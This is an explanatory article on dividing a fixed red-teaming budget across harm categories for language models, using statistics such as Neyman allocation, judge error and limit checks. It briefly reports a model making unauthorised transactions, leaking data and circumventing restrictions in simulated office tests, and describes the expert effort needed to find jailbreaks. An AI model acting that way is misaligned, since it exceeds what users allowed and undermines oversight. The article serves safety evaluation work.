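# How to divide a fixed red-teaming budget across harm categories

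## Harm categories, test budgets and failure rates

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, a program that answers written requests. The red team tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as drafting a fraudulent email or helping to break into a computer network. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that practice varies widely and few standards exist. An exercise starts from a threat model, which sets the limits of the test by describing the system, the people involved, and the outputs that count as harmful.

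Within those limits, teams define harm categories, which are named kinds of harmful behaviour that they test and report separately. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides malicious use into criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Developers often use narrower categories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has separate tests for child safety, self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity, among others. There is no standard list. Of two commonly used public test sets, HarmBench sorts 200 harmful behaviours into six categories and JailbreakBench sorts 100 into ten. The choice of list affects how the budget is divided. If a team gives every category an equal share, splitting one of six categories in two raises the share spent on that kind of harm from one-sixth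 (about 17%) to two-sevenths (about 29%).

### Why the budget is scarce

A trial is one independent attempt to produce a failure. It may be a single prompt, one sampled response, or a campaign in which the tester adapts to each answer. How much of the budget it uses depends heavily on which of these it is.

Automated trials are cheap, but judging the responses can be a large part of the cost. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, two runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours. Judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the cost because three judge models scored every response. Computing time depends on the attack method. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran 200 harmful requests against small models on a single graphics processor, with up to ten queries per request. Two attack methods took between half an hour and an hour per run,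 and a third took three to ten hours.

Expert time is much more expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, and finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert effort for the first and more than seven hours for the second. At seven hours per search, two experts each working a 40-hour week could complete about eleven searches. In 2026, the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

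The cost of finding a failure also differs between models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, put the cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's toolkit found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of finding one in those models is unknown.

Human judging adds a further cost that varies by category. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Judging chemistry or virology responses presumably requires a specialist. Many teams use a model as the judge instead. More than half of the evaluation tools CSET surveyed had AI scorers, and the documentation for those tools did not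 discuss how reliable the scores were.

### The problem in symbols

Let B be the budget, in dollars, hours or trials. The letter h stands for a harm category, n_h for the number of trials the team gives it, and c_h for the cost of one trial there. The team may choose any numbers n_h that satisfy

Σ c_h × n_h ≤ B,

where Σ means a sum over all the categories. Three more quantities describe each category:

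- The exposure weight w_h is the share of relevant real-world use that falls in the category. The weights add up to 1.
- The failure rate p_h is the chance that one trial, drawn by a stated procedure and judged by a stated rule, ends in failure.
- The severity weight s_h says how bad one failure is compared with a failure elsewhere, and someone has to set it by judgement.

The product w_h × p_h × s_h is the category's expected harm. The best n_h depends on whether the team wants to find failures or estimate how common they are. In both cases, p_h is the number the team would most like to know when planning the tests, but it can learn p_h only by running them.

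### An example with four categories

Suppose a team has a budget of B = 10,000 trials. Each trial is one prompt and one judged response, and costs the same in every category. All the figures below are invented.

| Harm category | Exposure weight w | Failure rate p | Severity weight s | Expected harm w × p × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.024 |
| Fraud | 0.30 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.030 |
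| Cyberattack help | 0.09 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.009 |
| Bioweapons help | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.010 |

These figures imply 24,000 harassment failures, 3,000 fraud failures, 90 cyberattack failures and one bioweapons failure per million relevant uses. Harassment accounts for almost nine-tenths of the failures but only a third of the expected harm. Fraud has the highest expected harm, although it doesn't rank first in exposure, failure rate or severity. The one bioweapons failure contributes more expected harm than the 90 cyberattack failures combined.

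A real team would not have all the values in this table. It might estimate w from usage logs and take s from a policy, but it would have to leave p blank or guess it based on an earlier model.

### How precisely trials measure a rate

Score a failure as 1 and any other outcome as 0. The average score over many trials is then p. A failure lies 1 − p above that average and occurs with probability p; a non-failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

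p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as failures become rare. Averaging over n independent trials divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

An even split of the budget gives each category 2,500 trials. For harassment, the standard error is then √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,500), or about 0.004. The measured rate will usually land within two standard errors of the true rate, so between roughly 3.2% and 4.8%, which is good enough for most purposes. For bioweapons help, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.0002, which is twice the rate the team is trying to measure. On average, 2,500 trials would produce 0.25 failures, and about 78% of the time they would produce none. Adding trials reduces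 the error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many.

The formula assumes independent trials, but responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A hundred responses to each of 25 prompts therefore provide less information than 2,500 independent draws from the category, and the true error is larger than the formula gives, sometimes much larger.

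### What a failure rate depends on

A model's fraud failure rate depends on the model's configuration, the source of the prompts, the testing procedure and the rule for judging responses, so a model has no single fraud failure rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are invalid because one of these factors differs between the two rates.

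Configuration alone can change a failure rate several-fold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in simulated office work at a rate of 38.0% without a confirmation policy and 7.4% with one. A confirmation policy is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user. Anthropic likewise found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text a developer places before a conversation, improved its model's handling of harmful requests.

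Failure rates depend as much on the choice of prompts. OpenAI built several of its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A team that multiplied such a rate by an exposure weight would overstate the expected harm. Prompts can also be too mild. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. In its "political activities" category, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had succeeded more than 80% of the time. They judged that complying with one of the category's ten prompts would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A team that relied on the 80% figure would have spent its budget on a weakness that was largely an artefact of the prompts.

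Failure rates also depend on whether a trial is one response or many. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined had reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second from a single response. That difference can outweigh most others between the methods. If a model fails on each response with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 392 independent responses is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

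The judge comes last, and its errors are the hardest to see from a table of results. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges from published research on the same model outputs. On 520 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the measured failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. Llama-3 came out safer than the older Llama-2 under the judge with the lowest rate and less safe under the judge with the highest. The cutoff for failure also changed the result. One judge that scored harm from 1 to 5 gave a failure rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as failure and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

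The lowest-scoring judge missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 failures that the human had marked, and 14 of those 16 were answers to misinformation requests. A team relying on that judge would think misinformation was a safe category and give it less of the budget.

Simple arithmetic shows how judge errors work. If a judge catches a share t of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the rate it reports will average

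t × p + f × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true failure rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 46% for one system, where it misses more failures than it wrongly flags, and 60% for the other, where it does the reverse. Judge errors distort the reported rate far more in rare categories. Suppose a judge catches every bioweapons failure in the example and wrongly flags only one harmless response in a thousand. In 10,000 trials it would report about eleven failures, only one of them real. Someone has to check the flagged responses by hand, which uses part of the same budget.

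### How far real categories differ

Allocation depends on failure rates as well as exposure and severity, because categories fail at different rates. In the invented example, the rates span a factor of 400. Real categories also differ widely, although much of the evidence measures the effort needed to break a model rather than its failure rate.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs per request for at least half the requests in a category to succeed. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a small model with extra safety training, this amount varied about fivefold across categories under one low-compute, template-based attack. Harassment and bullying was the hardest category to break and cybercrime the easiest. Safety training had raised the average across all categories from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, but the effect was uneven. The large gains were in harassment, misinformation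 and general harm, while cybercrime and illegal activities became easier to exploit per unit of computation than before the training. The researchers think uneven coverage in the training data is the likely reason. The result covers only one model and one attack, and the 200 requests over six categories average about 33 per category, so the exact order of neighbouring categories is unreliable.

In the most advanced systems the gap is wider and runs in the opposite direction. AISI found it much easier to break safeguards outside biological misuse than within it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who heads the institute's red team, says one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, a factor of thirty. Davies calls time a rough metric. If attempts were independent and had a fixed failure rate p, the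 first failure would take 1/p attempts on average, and thirty times the effort would mean one-thirtieth of the rate. Experts learn from each refusal, so this conversion does not hold for them, and their hours are better treated as the effort needed to break a safeguard. The cause of the gap is less doubtful. Companies have put dedicated effort into preventing biological misuse, including extra monitoring models that may cover only that category. Protection also varies within a category, and AISI saw some malicious requests answered without a jailbreak, so any single p_h is an average over well-protected and poorly protected requests.

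OpenAI reports actual failure rates, though for accidents in office work rather than deliberate misuse. Without the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were 38.0% for unauthorised transactions, 14.1% for leaking data, 2.9% for destructive actions and 0.4% for circumventing restrictions. The tests were deliberately adversarial, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But OpenAI measured all the categories in one suite, and the highest rate is nearly a hundred times the lowest. With the policy in place, data leaks (8.8%) overtook unauthorised transactions (7.4%), so a team that had ranked its categories by the first results would have started the second round of testing with the wrong one.

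## Three goals that call for different allocations

Even if the team in the example knew every failure rate in its table, it could not divide its 10,000 trials until it had decided what they were for. It might want to find failures so that the developer can fix them, or to estimate how often each kind occurs. Or it might have to check whether a failure rate is below a set limit, perhaps as a condition of release. Each goal has its own objective function, a formula for how much a given allocation is worth, and the best allocation for one goal can be close to the worst for another.

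### The three tasks of safety validation

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars drew similar distinctions earlier. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review methods for testing such machines in simulation. Let x stand for everything the simulator can vary in one run, such as the weather or the behaviour of other drivers, and let u(x) be how likely x is in real operation. The survey covers three tasks:

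- Falsification means finding any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding the x with the highest u(x) among those that make the system fail.
- Failure probability estimation means calculating the chance that a run drawn at random from u ends in failure.

Falsification doesn't use the distribution u, so the tester can choose x in any way that works, but a failure probability has no meaning until someone specifies u. In red-teaming, the exposure weights specify part of u, namely how real use divides among the categories. The rest of u is the mix of requests within each category, which is usually harder to know.

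Checking a limit builds on the third task. Corso and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis test of whether the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The amount of testing needed then depends on what chance of a wrong verdict the tester will accept.

### Finding failures

The simplest objective for a search is the expected number of failures,

Σ p_h × n_h.

Every extra trial in a category adds p_h to this sum, however many trials came before it. The best allocation therefore puts the whole budget into the category with the highest failure rate. In the example, that category is harassment, where 10,000 trials produce 400 failures on average, but the team learns nothing about the other three categories.

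Weighting each failure by its severity changes the objective to Σ s_h × p_h × n_h. One trial is worth 0.04 in harassment, 0.1 in fraud, 0.1 in cyberattack help and 1 in bioweapons help, so all 10,000 trials go to bioweapons. Those trials produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. If the team also weights by exposure, each trial is worth the expected harm in the table, and the whole budget goes to fraud.

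All three objectives are linear, so each puts the whole budget into a single category unless there is a tie. The resulting allocation is also very sensitive to the weights. If someone had set the severity of a bioweapons failure at 900 instead of 10,000, a trial there would be worth 0.09 and bioweapons would get none of the budget.

A linear count also values the 400th harassment failure as much as the first. A team that mainly wants to know which categories can fail at all might instead maximise the number of categories with at least one failure. The chance that n trials produce a failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − exp(−p × n) when p is small. The objective is then

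Σ [1 − exp(−p_h × n_h)].

One more trial in category h raises this sum by about p_h × exp(−p_h × n_h). At the best allocation that gain is the same everywhere, because otherwise the team could improve the total by moving a trial from one category to another. Calling the common gain λ and solving for n_h gives

n_h = ln(p_h / λ) / p_h.

With 10,000 trials, λ is about 0.000053, and the allocation is 166 trials for harassment, 524 for fraud, 2,940 for cyberattack help and 6,370 for bioweapons help. The chances of finding at least one failure in these categories are 99.9%, 99.5%, 95% and 47%, respectively. On average, the team finds failures in 3.41 categories, compared with 3.14 with an even split.

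When the budget is large enough, the rarest failures get the most trials here because the common ones turn up quickly. But with fewer than about 2,900 trials, the same formula assigns no trials to bioweapons, and with fewer than about 320, it assigns none to cyberattack help either.

### Debug testing and operational testing

None of these objectives accounts for what happens after testers find a failure. Software engineers have argued for decades over whether testers should choose the inputs they think most likely to fail, which is called debug testing, or draw inputs at random with the frequencies expected in use, which is called operational testing. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares the two mathematically. It measures success by delivered reliability, meaning how rarely the program fails in use once the testers have fixed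 everything they found.

The model divides a program's failing inputs into failure regions, each of which is a set of inputs that one fix repairs. Region i causes failures in operation at rate q_i, and a single debug test hits it with probability d_i. After T tests the region has escaped detection with probability (1 − d_i)ᵀ, so the expected failure rate that remains is

Σ q_i × (1 − d_i)ᵀ.

For operational testing, q_i replaces d_i. If the program has only one failure region, debug testing is better exactly when d exceeds q. If a debug test costs more than an operational one and both rates are small, debug testing is better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows exceeds q times the number of operational tests it allows.

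With several regions, finding more failures no longer guarantees a more reliable program. A tester may fix one fault after another in regions that hardly matter in use, with almost no effect on reliability, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare". They also worked out how a tester with a fixed total detection rate should divide it among the regions. The tester never gains by giving a region a higher detection rate than another region that fails more often in use. If there is time for only one test, all the effort should go to the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, the best division approaches an equal one. The red-teaming example is much the same, in that the best allocation starts with the common failures and extends to the rare ones as the budget grows.

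In one of their numerical cases, a program has one region with a failure rate of 1% and five with 0.1% each, and the target is a total of 1% or less. A debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each region, with a 1% chance of hitting the large region and a 50% chance of hitting each small one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, while six operational tests do so 9% of the time. But the debug tester has a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester. On average the debug tester leaves a slightly lower failure rate (1.24% against 1.44%), so the better method depends on whether the goal is a low average failure rate or a high chance of meeting the target. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) extended the model to programs that start with different faults and found stronger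 arguments for operational testing than the earlier work had.

The model leaves severity out, although Frankl and colleagues note that testers could apply it separately to failures of each severity. Delivered reliability also suggests a further objective for the red team. Suppose each harm category is one failure region, and a single discovered failure lets the developer repair the whole category. The expected harm that remains is then about

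Σ w_h × s_h × p_h × exp(−p_h × n_h).

The allocation that minimises total expected harm is 188, 634, 2,832 and 6,347 trials, which is very close to the one that maximises the number of categories with a failure. It reduces total expected harm from 0.073 to 0.006. Putting every trial into harassment would leave 0.049, and putting every trial into bioweapons would leave 0.067. Pure operational testing, which allocates trials in proportion to exposure, would leave 0.014, mostly because bioweapons would get only 100 trials.

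These numbers are optimistic because they assume, as Frankl and colleagues do, that every fix works completely and breaks nothing else. Language models are harder to fix. In the small model described earlier, safety training made harassment much harder to elicit but cybercrime easier. If a fix removes only some of a category's failures, later trials in that category remain more useful, and the best allocation shifts partly back towards the common harms.

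### Estimating failure rates

A team that wants to estimate rates needs a measurement sample, which is a set of trials drawn with known probabilities. It has no reason to prefer trials that fail. It wants small standard errors, and how small they should be depends on how people will use the estimates.

One goal is equal absolute precision, where the estimate for every category has the same standard error in percentage points. The standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), so n_h must be proportional to p_h(1 − p_h). In the example, this gives 7,773 trials to harassment, 2,004 to fraud, 202 to cyberattack help and 20 to bioweapons help, with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points in each category. That is precise enough for harassment, but it is 22 times the true bioweapons rate, and the 20 bioweapons trials would almost certainly find no failures.

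The alternative is equal relative precision, where each standard error is the same fraction of its rate. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p) / (p × n)), so n_h must be proportional to (1 − p_h) / p_h. Bioweapons help now gets 90% of the budget and harassment gets 22 trials. The expected number of failures is about 0.9 in each category, and each standard error is slightly larger than the rate, so all four estimates are poor. Reducing the relative error to 20% in every category would take about 278,000 trials in total.

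| Objective | Harassment | Fraud | Cyberattack help | Bioweapons help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most failures | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most severity-weighted failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Most categories with at least one failure | 166 | 524 | 2,940 | 6,370 |
| Least expected harm after fixes | 188 | 634 | 2,832 | 6,347 |
| Equal absolute precision | 7,773 | 2,004 | 202 | 20 |
| Equal relative precision | 22 | 89 | 898 | 8,991 |

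*Trials per category from a budget of 10,000. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.*

A team may also want a single overall failure rate, with each category weighted by its exposure. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of this rate, and it differs from every row of the table.

OpenAI now uses a form of operational testing, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, to forecast how a model will behave after release. Its researchers replay past user conversations with a new model and measure how often the model misbehaves. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at behaviours whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 92% of cases. Forecasts from a set of deliberately challenging prompts were right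 in only 54%, which is barely better than chance. The researchers had registered their forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance, which makes the result more credible.

Like other operational testing, the method tends to miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method represents only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. In the example, bioweapons failures occur once per million relevant uses, so replaying 100,000 conversations would most likely show none.

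### Checking a limit

Here the team has a limit ℓ_h for each category and wants to clear as many categories as it can. It also wants to keep the chance of clearing an unsafe category below some small number α. As an objective, this is to maximise

Σ P(category h is cleared),

subject to P(category h is cleared) ≤ α whenever p_h ≥ ℓ_h.

Suppose a team clears a category only after a clean result, meaning a set of trials with no failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that, for α = 5%, this takes 2,995 trials for a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000 and 29,956 for a limit of one in 10,000. Running only half the required trials does not clear the category. With 10,000 trials, the team could test three categories against the looser limit but could not clear even one against the stricter limit. It should therefore work out which checks it can complete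 and skip the rest, whereas a team searching for failures gets some value from every trial.

The goal also affects which attacks are worth running. Any attack that succeeds often is useful for a search, but a check needs attacks that succeed more often against an unacceptable model than against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unacceptable model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so a single campaign is nine times as likely to fail if the model is acceptable. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure is not evidence either way. Kaur counts each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

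Software testers often search for failures without first setting a limit, so they have no principled way to decide when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose automated testing tool helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough or how much risk could remain, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

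Böhme suggests estimating the remaining risk with a method from ecology. The chance that the next test shows a new kind of behaviour is roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 20 behaviours appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the estimate would be 0.2%. When no test has exposed an error, this is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next one will. The estimate applies to the distribution the tests came from, so it is a poor guide to real use if the testers chose unusual inputs.

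### Why a count of failures is not a rate

The example shows that a raw failure count is a poor measure of risk. Testing the same model, the team finds 400 failures in 10,000 trials (4%) if every trial goes to harassment, about 128 (1.3%) with an even split, and about one (0.01%) if every trial goes to bioweapons. The model's failure rate across all relevant use, weighted by exposure, is 2.7%. None of the three allocations produces that number unless the team calculates a rate for each category and then reweights.

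Reweighting by category is not enough if the team also searched for failures within categories. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that locates runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Their search deliberately concentrated on conditions where the network fails, and the network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 simulated approaches (57.2%). They estimated that it would miss the runway in 0.58% of approaches in normal operation.

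For language models, repeated attempts inflate a success rate in a similar way, even without any attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned earlier to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. Their judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, which used a different judge and one response per prompt, had reported 31%.

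Estimating deployment risk from an attack success rate also requires knowing how often real users make such attempts, how hard they try and how closely their requests resemble the test prompts. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check.

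The same gap affects clean results. A model could pass every test prompt and still fail on most real requests if the test almost never draws the requests that cause failures. Kaur points out that a clean result therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless we assume some link between the test prompts and real use.

Much red-teaming aims to find failures rather than estimate their rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as often a kind of existence proof, which shows that a failure is possible and gives the developer an example to study. One reproducible failure is enough for that, no matter how the team found it.

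### Whether one good estimate can serve every goal

Moss and colleagues argue that a tester who concentrates on estimating the probability of failure also accomplishes the other two validation tasks, finding examples of failures and identifying the most likely one. Estimating the probability well involves learning which inputs fail and how likely each one is.

Their method uses the inputs tested so far to fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts whether an untested input will fail. Each round, it picks one new input where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between failure and success, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favour inputs that are likely in operation. At the end, the method runs the surrogate, which takes little compute, over a fine grid of inputs and estimates the failure rate by weighting each predicted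 failure by its likelihood in use. In the runway study, the estimate settled after just over 400 simulated approaches. Ordinary random testing would have found only about six failures in all 999.

An experiment on an artificial problem with a known answer supports the argument but also shows that the goals compete for trials. With 90 trials and only the rule that samples predicted failure regions, 71% of trials failed, and the estimated failure probability was off by 22%. With only the rule that explores uncertain inputs, 4% of trials failed, but the estimate was off by 4.4%. Using all three rules gave the smallest error, 3.6%, and found a more likely failure than any other combination did, but it produced fewer than half as many failures as the best search rule.

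The method depends on conditions that held in the runway study. Two numbers, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, described each simulated approach, and similar approaches tended to have similar outcomes. The researchers also had a model of which approaches are common, and they acknowledge that the estimated probability depends heavily on it. Requests to a language model can't be described so simply, and a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer. The frequency of rare kinds of misuse is also poorly known. Without a good surrogate, a team that has estimated a category's failure rate still doesn't know which requests will fail and has to search for them separately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 accordingly reports the two kinds of evidence separately, with jailbreak tests in a section on robustness and forecasts from simulated deployment in a section on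 alignment.

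## Neyman allocation when failure rates are roughly known

A team can estimate the overall, exposure-weighted failure rate, Σ w_h × p_h, by running random trials in each category and using the measured failure rates for p_h. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate because the team samples each category, or stratum, separately. Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of trials among the categories to make this estimate as precise as possible.

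### Deriving the rule

Let σ_h be the standard deviation of a single trial in category h, which is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). The measured rate in that category has variance σ_h² / n_h. Multiplying a rate by w_h multiplies its variance by w_h², and the variances of independent samples add up, so the variance of the overall estimate is

V = Σ w_h² × σ_h² / n_h.

The team wants to make V as small as possible while the n_h add up to n, the total number of trials. A Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that acts as the price of one trial, turns this into a problem without a constraint. The team sets the derivative of

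Σ w_h² × σ_h² / n_h + λ × (Σ n_h − n)

with respect to each n_h to zero, which gives

w_h² × σ_h² / n_h² = λ.

The left-hand side is approximately the drop in variance from one more trial in category h. At the best allocation, then, an extra trial helps equally in every category. Solving for n_h, and choosing λ so that the trials add up to n, gives

n_h = n × w_h × σ_h / Σ w_k × σ_k,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all categories. Each category's share is proportional to its exposure weight times its standard deviation, and the variance falls to (Σ w_h × σ_h)² / n.

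The formula rarely gives whole numbers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes an exact method for allocating whole trials. The team starts with one trial in every category, then gives each further trial to the category where it reduces the variance most. Adding a trial to a category that already has n_h trials reduces the variance by w_h² × σ_h² / (n_h × (n_h + 1)). The paper shows that this method gives the best whole-number allocation at every budget, among those with at least one trial per category.

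Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, derived the rule without calculus. He split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided, and showed that this term is zero when each stratum's sample size is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Alexander Tchouproff had published the idea in 1923, but Neyman did not credit him. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, suggest that, on a charitable reading, this was an oversight. They think Neyman's paper had more influence because Tchouproff's papers were abstract and far from practical use.

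The textbook *Sampling Techniques* (Cochran, 1977) gives an example that estimates the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of about 2.4 million people. Sampling the 16 largest cities and the other 48 separately, in proportion to the number of cities in each group, reduces it to 1.4 million, and taking 12 from each group reduces it to 1.0 million. There are a third as many large cities as other cities, but their populations have about three times the standard deviation. Multiplying the number of cities by the standard deviation therefore gives nearly the same result for both groups, so an even split is close to the Neyman allocation.

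In the red-teaming example, the products w_h × σ_h are 0.118 for harassment, 0.030 for fraud, 0.0028 for cyberattack help and 0.0001 for bioweapons help. Out of 10,000 trials, Neyman allocation assigns 7,819 to harassment, 1,985 to fraud, 189 to cyberattack help and 7 to bioweapons help.

The standard deviation in the rule, σ_h, describes how much single trials vary, not how unsure the team is about p_h, so a category that nobody has tested may have a σ_h close to zero. σ_h is largest when the failure rate is 50%, so the rule does not always give the most trials to the categories that fail most. If two categories have the same exposure, one that fails 99% of the time gets as few trials as one that fails 1% of the time.

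### Proportional allocation

The simplest alternative is proportional allocation, which gives each category a share of the trials equal to its exposure weight. In the example, the categories get 6,000, 3,000, 900 and 100 trials. The overall failure rate is then the number of failures divided by the number of trials, with no reweighting.

Proportional allocation is also the best choice by a different criterion. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the two rules using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a large error whatever the true failure rates are. For a stratified estimate, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

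2 × exp(−2ε² / Σ(w_h² / n_h)).

This bound does not depend on the failure rates. Minimising Σ w_h² / n_h makes it as tight as possible, and the same Lagrangian argument gives n_h proportional to w_h. Proportional allocation therefore gives the best guarantee of this kind when the team knows nothing about the rates. Neyman allocation gives the smallest variance, but the team must know the rates to use it.

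In the example, Neyman allocation estimates the overall failure rate only slightly more precisely than proportional allocation. The standard error is 0.150 percentage points with Neyman allocation, 0.162 with proportional allocation, and 0.243 with an even split. Harassment accounts for most of the exposure and most of the variance, so both Neyman and proportional allocation give it most of the trials.

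### Adding severity and cost

A team may care more about total expected harm, Σ w_h × s_h × p_h, which is 0.073 in the example. Severity multiplies each measured rate in the same way as exposure does, so the variance becomes Σ w_h² × s_h² × σ_h² / n_h. Choi and colleagues' derivation covers any sum of the form Σ a_h / n_h, which is smallest when n_h is proportional to √a_h. Here that gives

n_h proportional to w_h × s_h × σ_h.

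The products are now 0.118, 0.298, 0.284 and 1.000, so the allocation is 691, 1,755, 1,673 and 5,880 trials. Bioweapons help goes from 7 trials to well over half the budget.

When trials differ in cost, the constraint is Σ c_h × n_h ≤ B. The derivative condition becomes w_h² × s_h² × σ_h² / n_h² = λ × c_h, and the solution is

n_h proportional to w_h × s_h × σ_h / √c_h.

Cochran proves the version without severity and shows that the same rule both maximizes precision for a fixed cost and minimizes cost for a fixed precision. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (Yu and Zhao, 2026) applies the same correction to database queries, where drawing a record takes longer from some parts of a table than from others.

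Suppose a bioweapons trial costs 25 times as much as any other because a specialist has to judge the response, and the budget would pay for 10,000 ordinary trials. The best allocation is then 206, 524, 499 and 351 trials. Bioweapons help gets the 351, far fewer than before, but its share of the spending rises from 59% to 88% because spending in a category is proportional to w_h × s_h × σ_h × √c_h. The standard error of the estimate rises from 0.017 to 0.057, which is more than three-quarters of the total being estimated.

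### How the rule treats rare failures

When failures are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1, so σ_h is close to √p_h. Without severity, the rule gives each category a share proportional to w_h × √p_h. If two categories have equal exposure but one fails a hundred times less often, it gets a tenth as many trials as the other. Serious misuse usually has both low exposure and a low failure rate, and the two effects multiply. Bioweapons help has one-sixtieth of harassment's exposure and about one-twentieth of its standard deviation, so it gets about 1/1,200 as many trials.

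This is reasonable if the team only wants to know the overall failure rate. Cyberattack help and bioweapons help together contribute 0.009 percentage points to a rate of 2.7%, so even a large relative error in either would barely change the total.

With severity included, the share is proportional to w_h × s_h × √p_h, which is the same as

(w_h × s_h × p_h) / √p_h.

The numerator is the category's expected harm, so if two categories have equal expected harm, the one with rarer failures gets more trials. If its failure rate is 100 times lower, it gets 10 times as many. In the example, cyberattack help and bioweapons help have nearly equal expected harm (0.009 and 0.010), but bioweapons help gets 3.5 times as many trials. Fraud has three times the expected harm of bioweapons help but gets less than a third as many trials.

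Harm concentrated in a few severe failures is harder to measure than the same harm spread over many mild ones. A thousand fraud trials would produce about ten failures, and one more or one fewer would change the fraud estimate by a tenth. A thousand bioweapons trials would usually produce none, and a single failure would raise the estimate from zero to ten times the true value.

### What a wrong allocation costs

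Let a_h be the share of trials that a category actually gets and a*_h its share under the best allocation. Substituting both into the variance formula gives

variance with the actual shares / smallest possible variance = Σ (a*_h)² / a_h.

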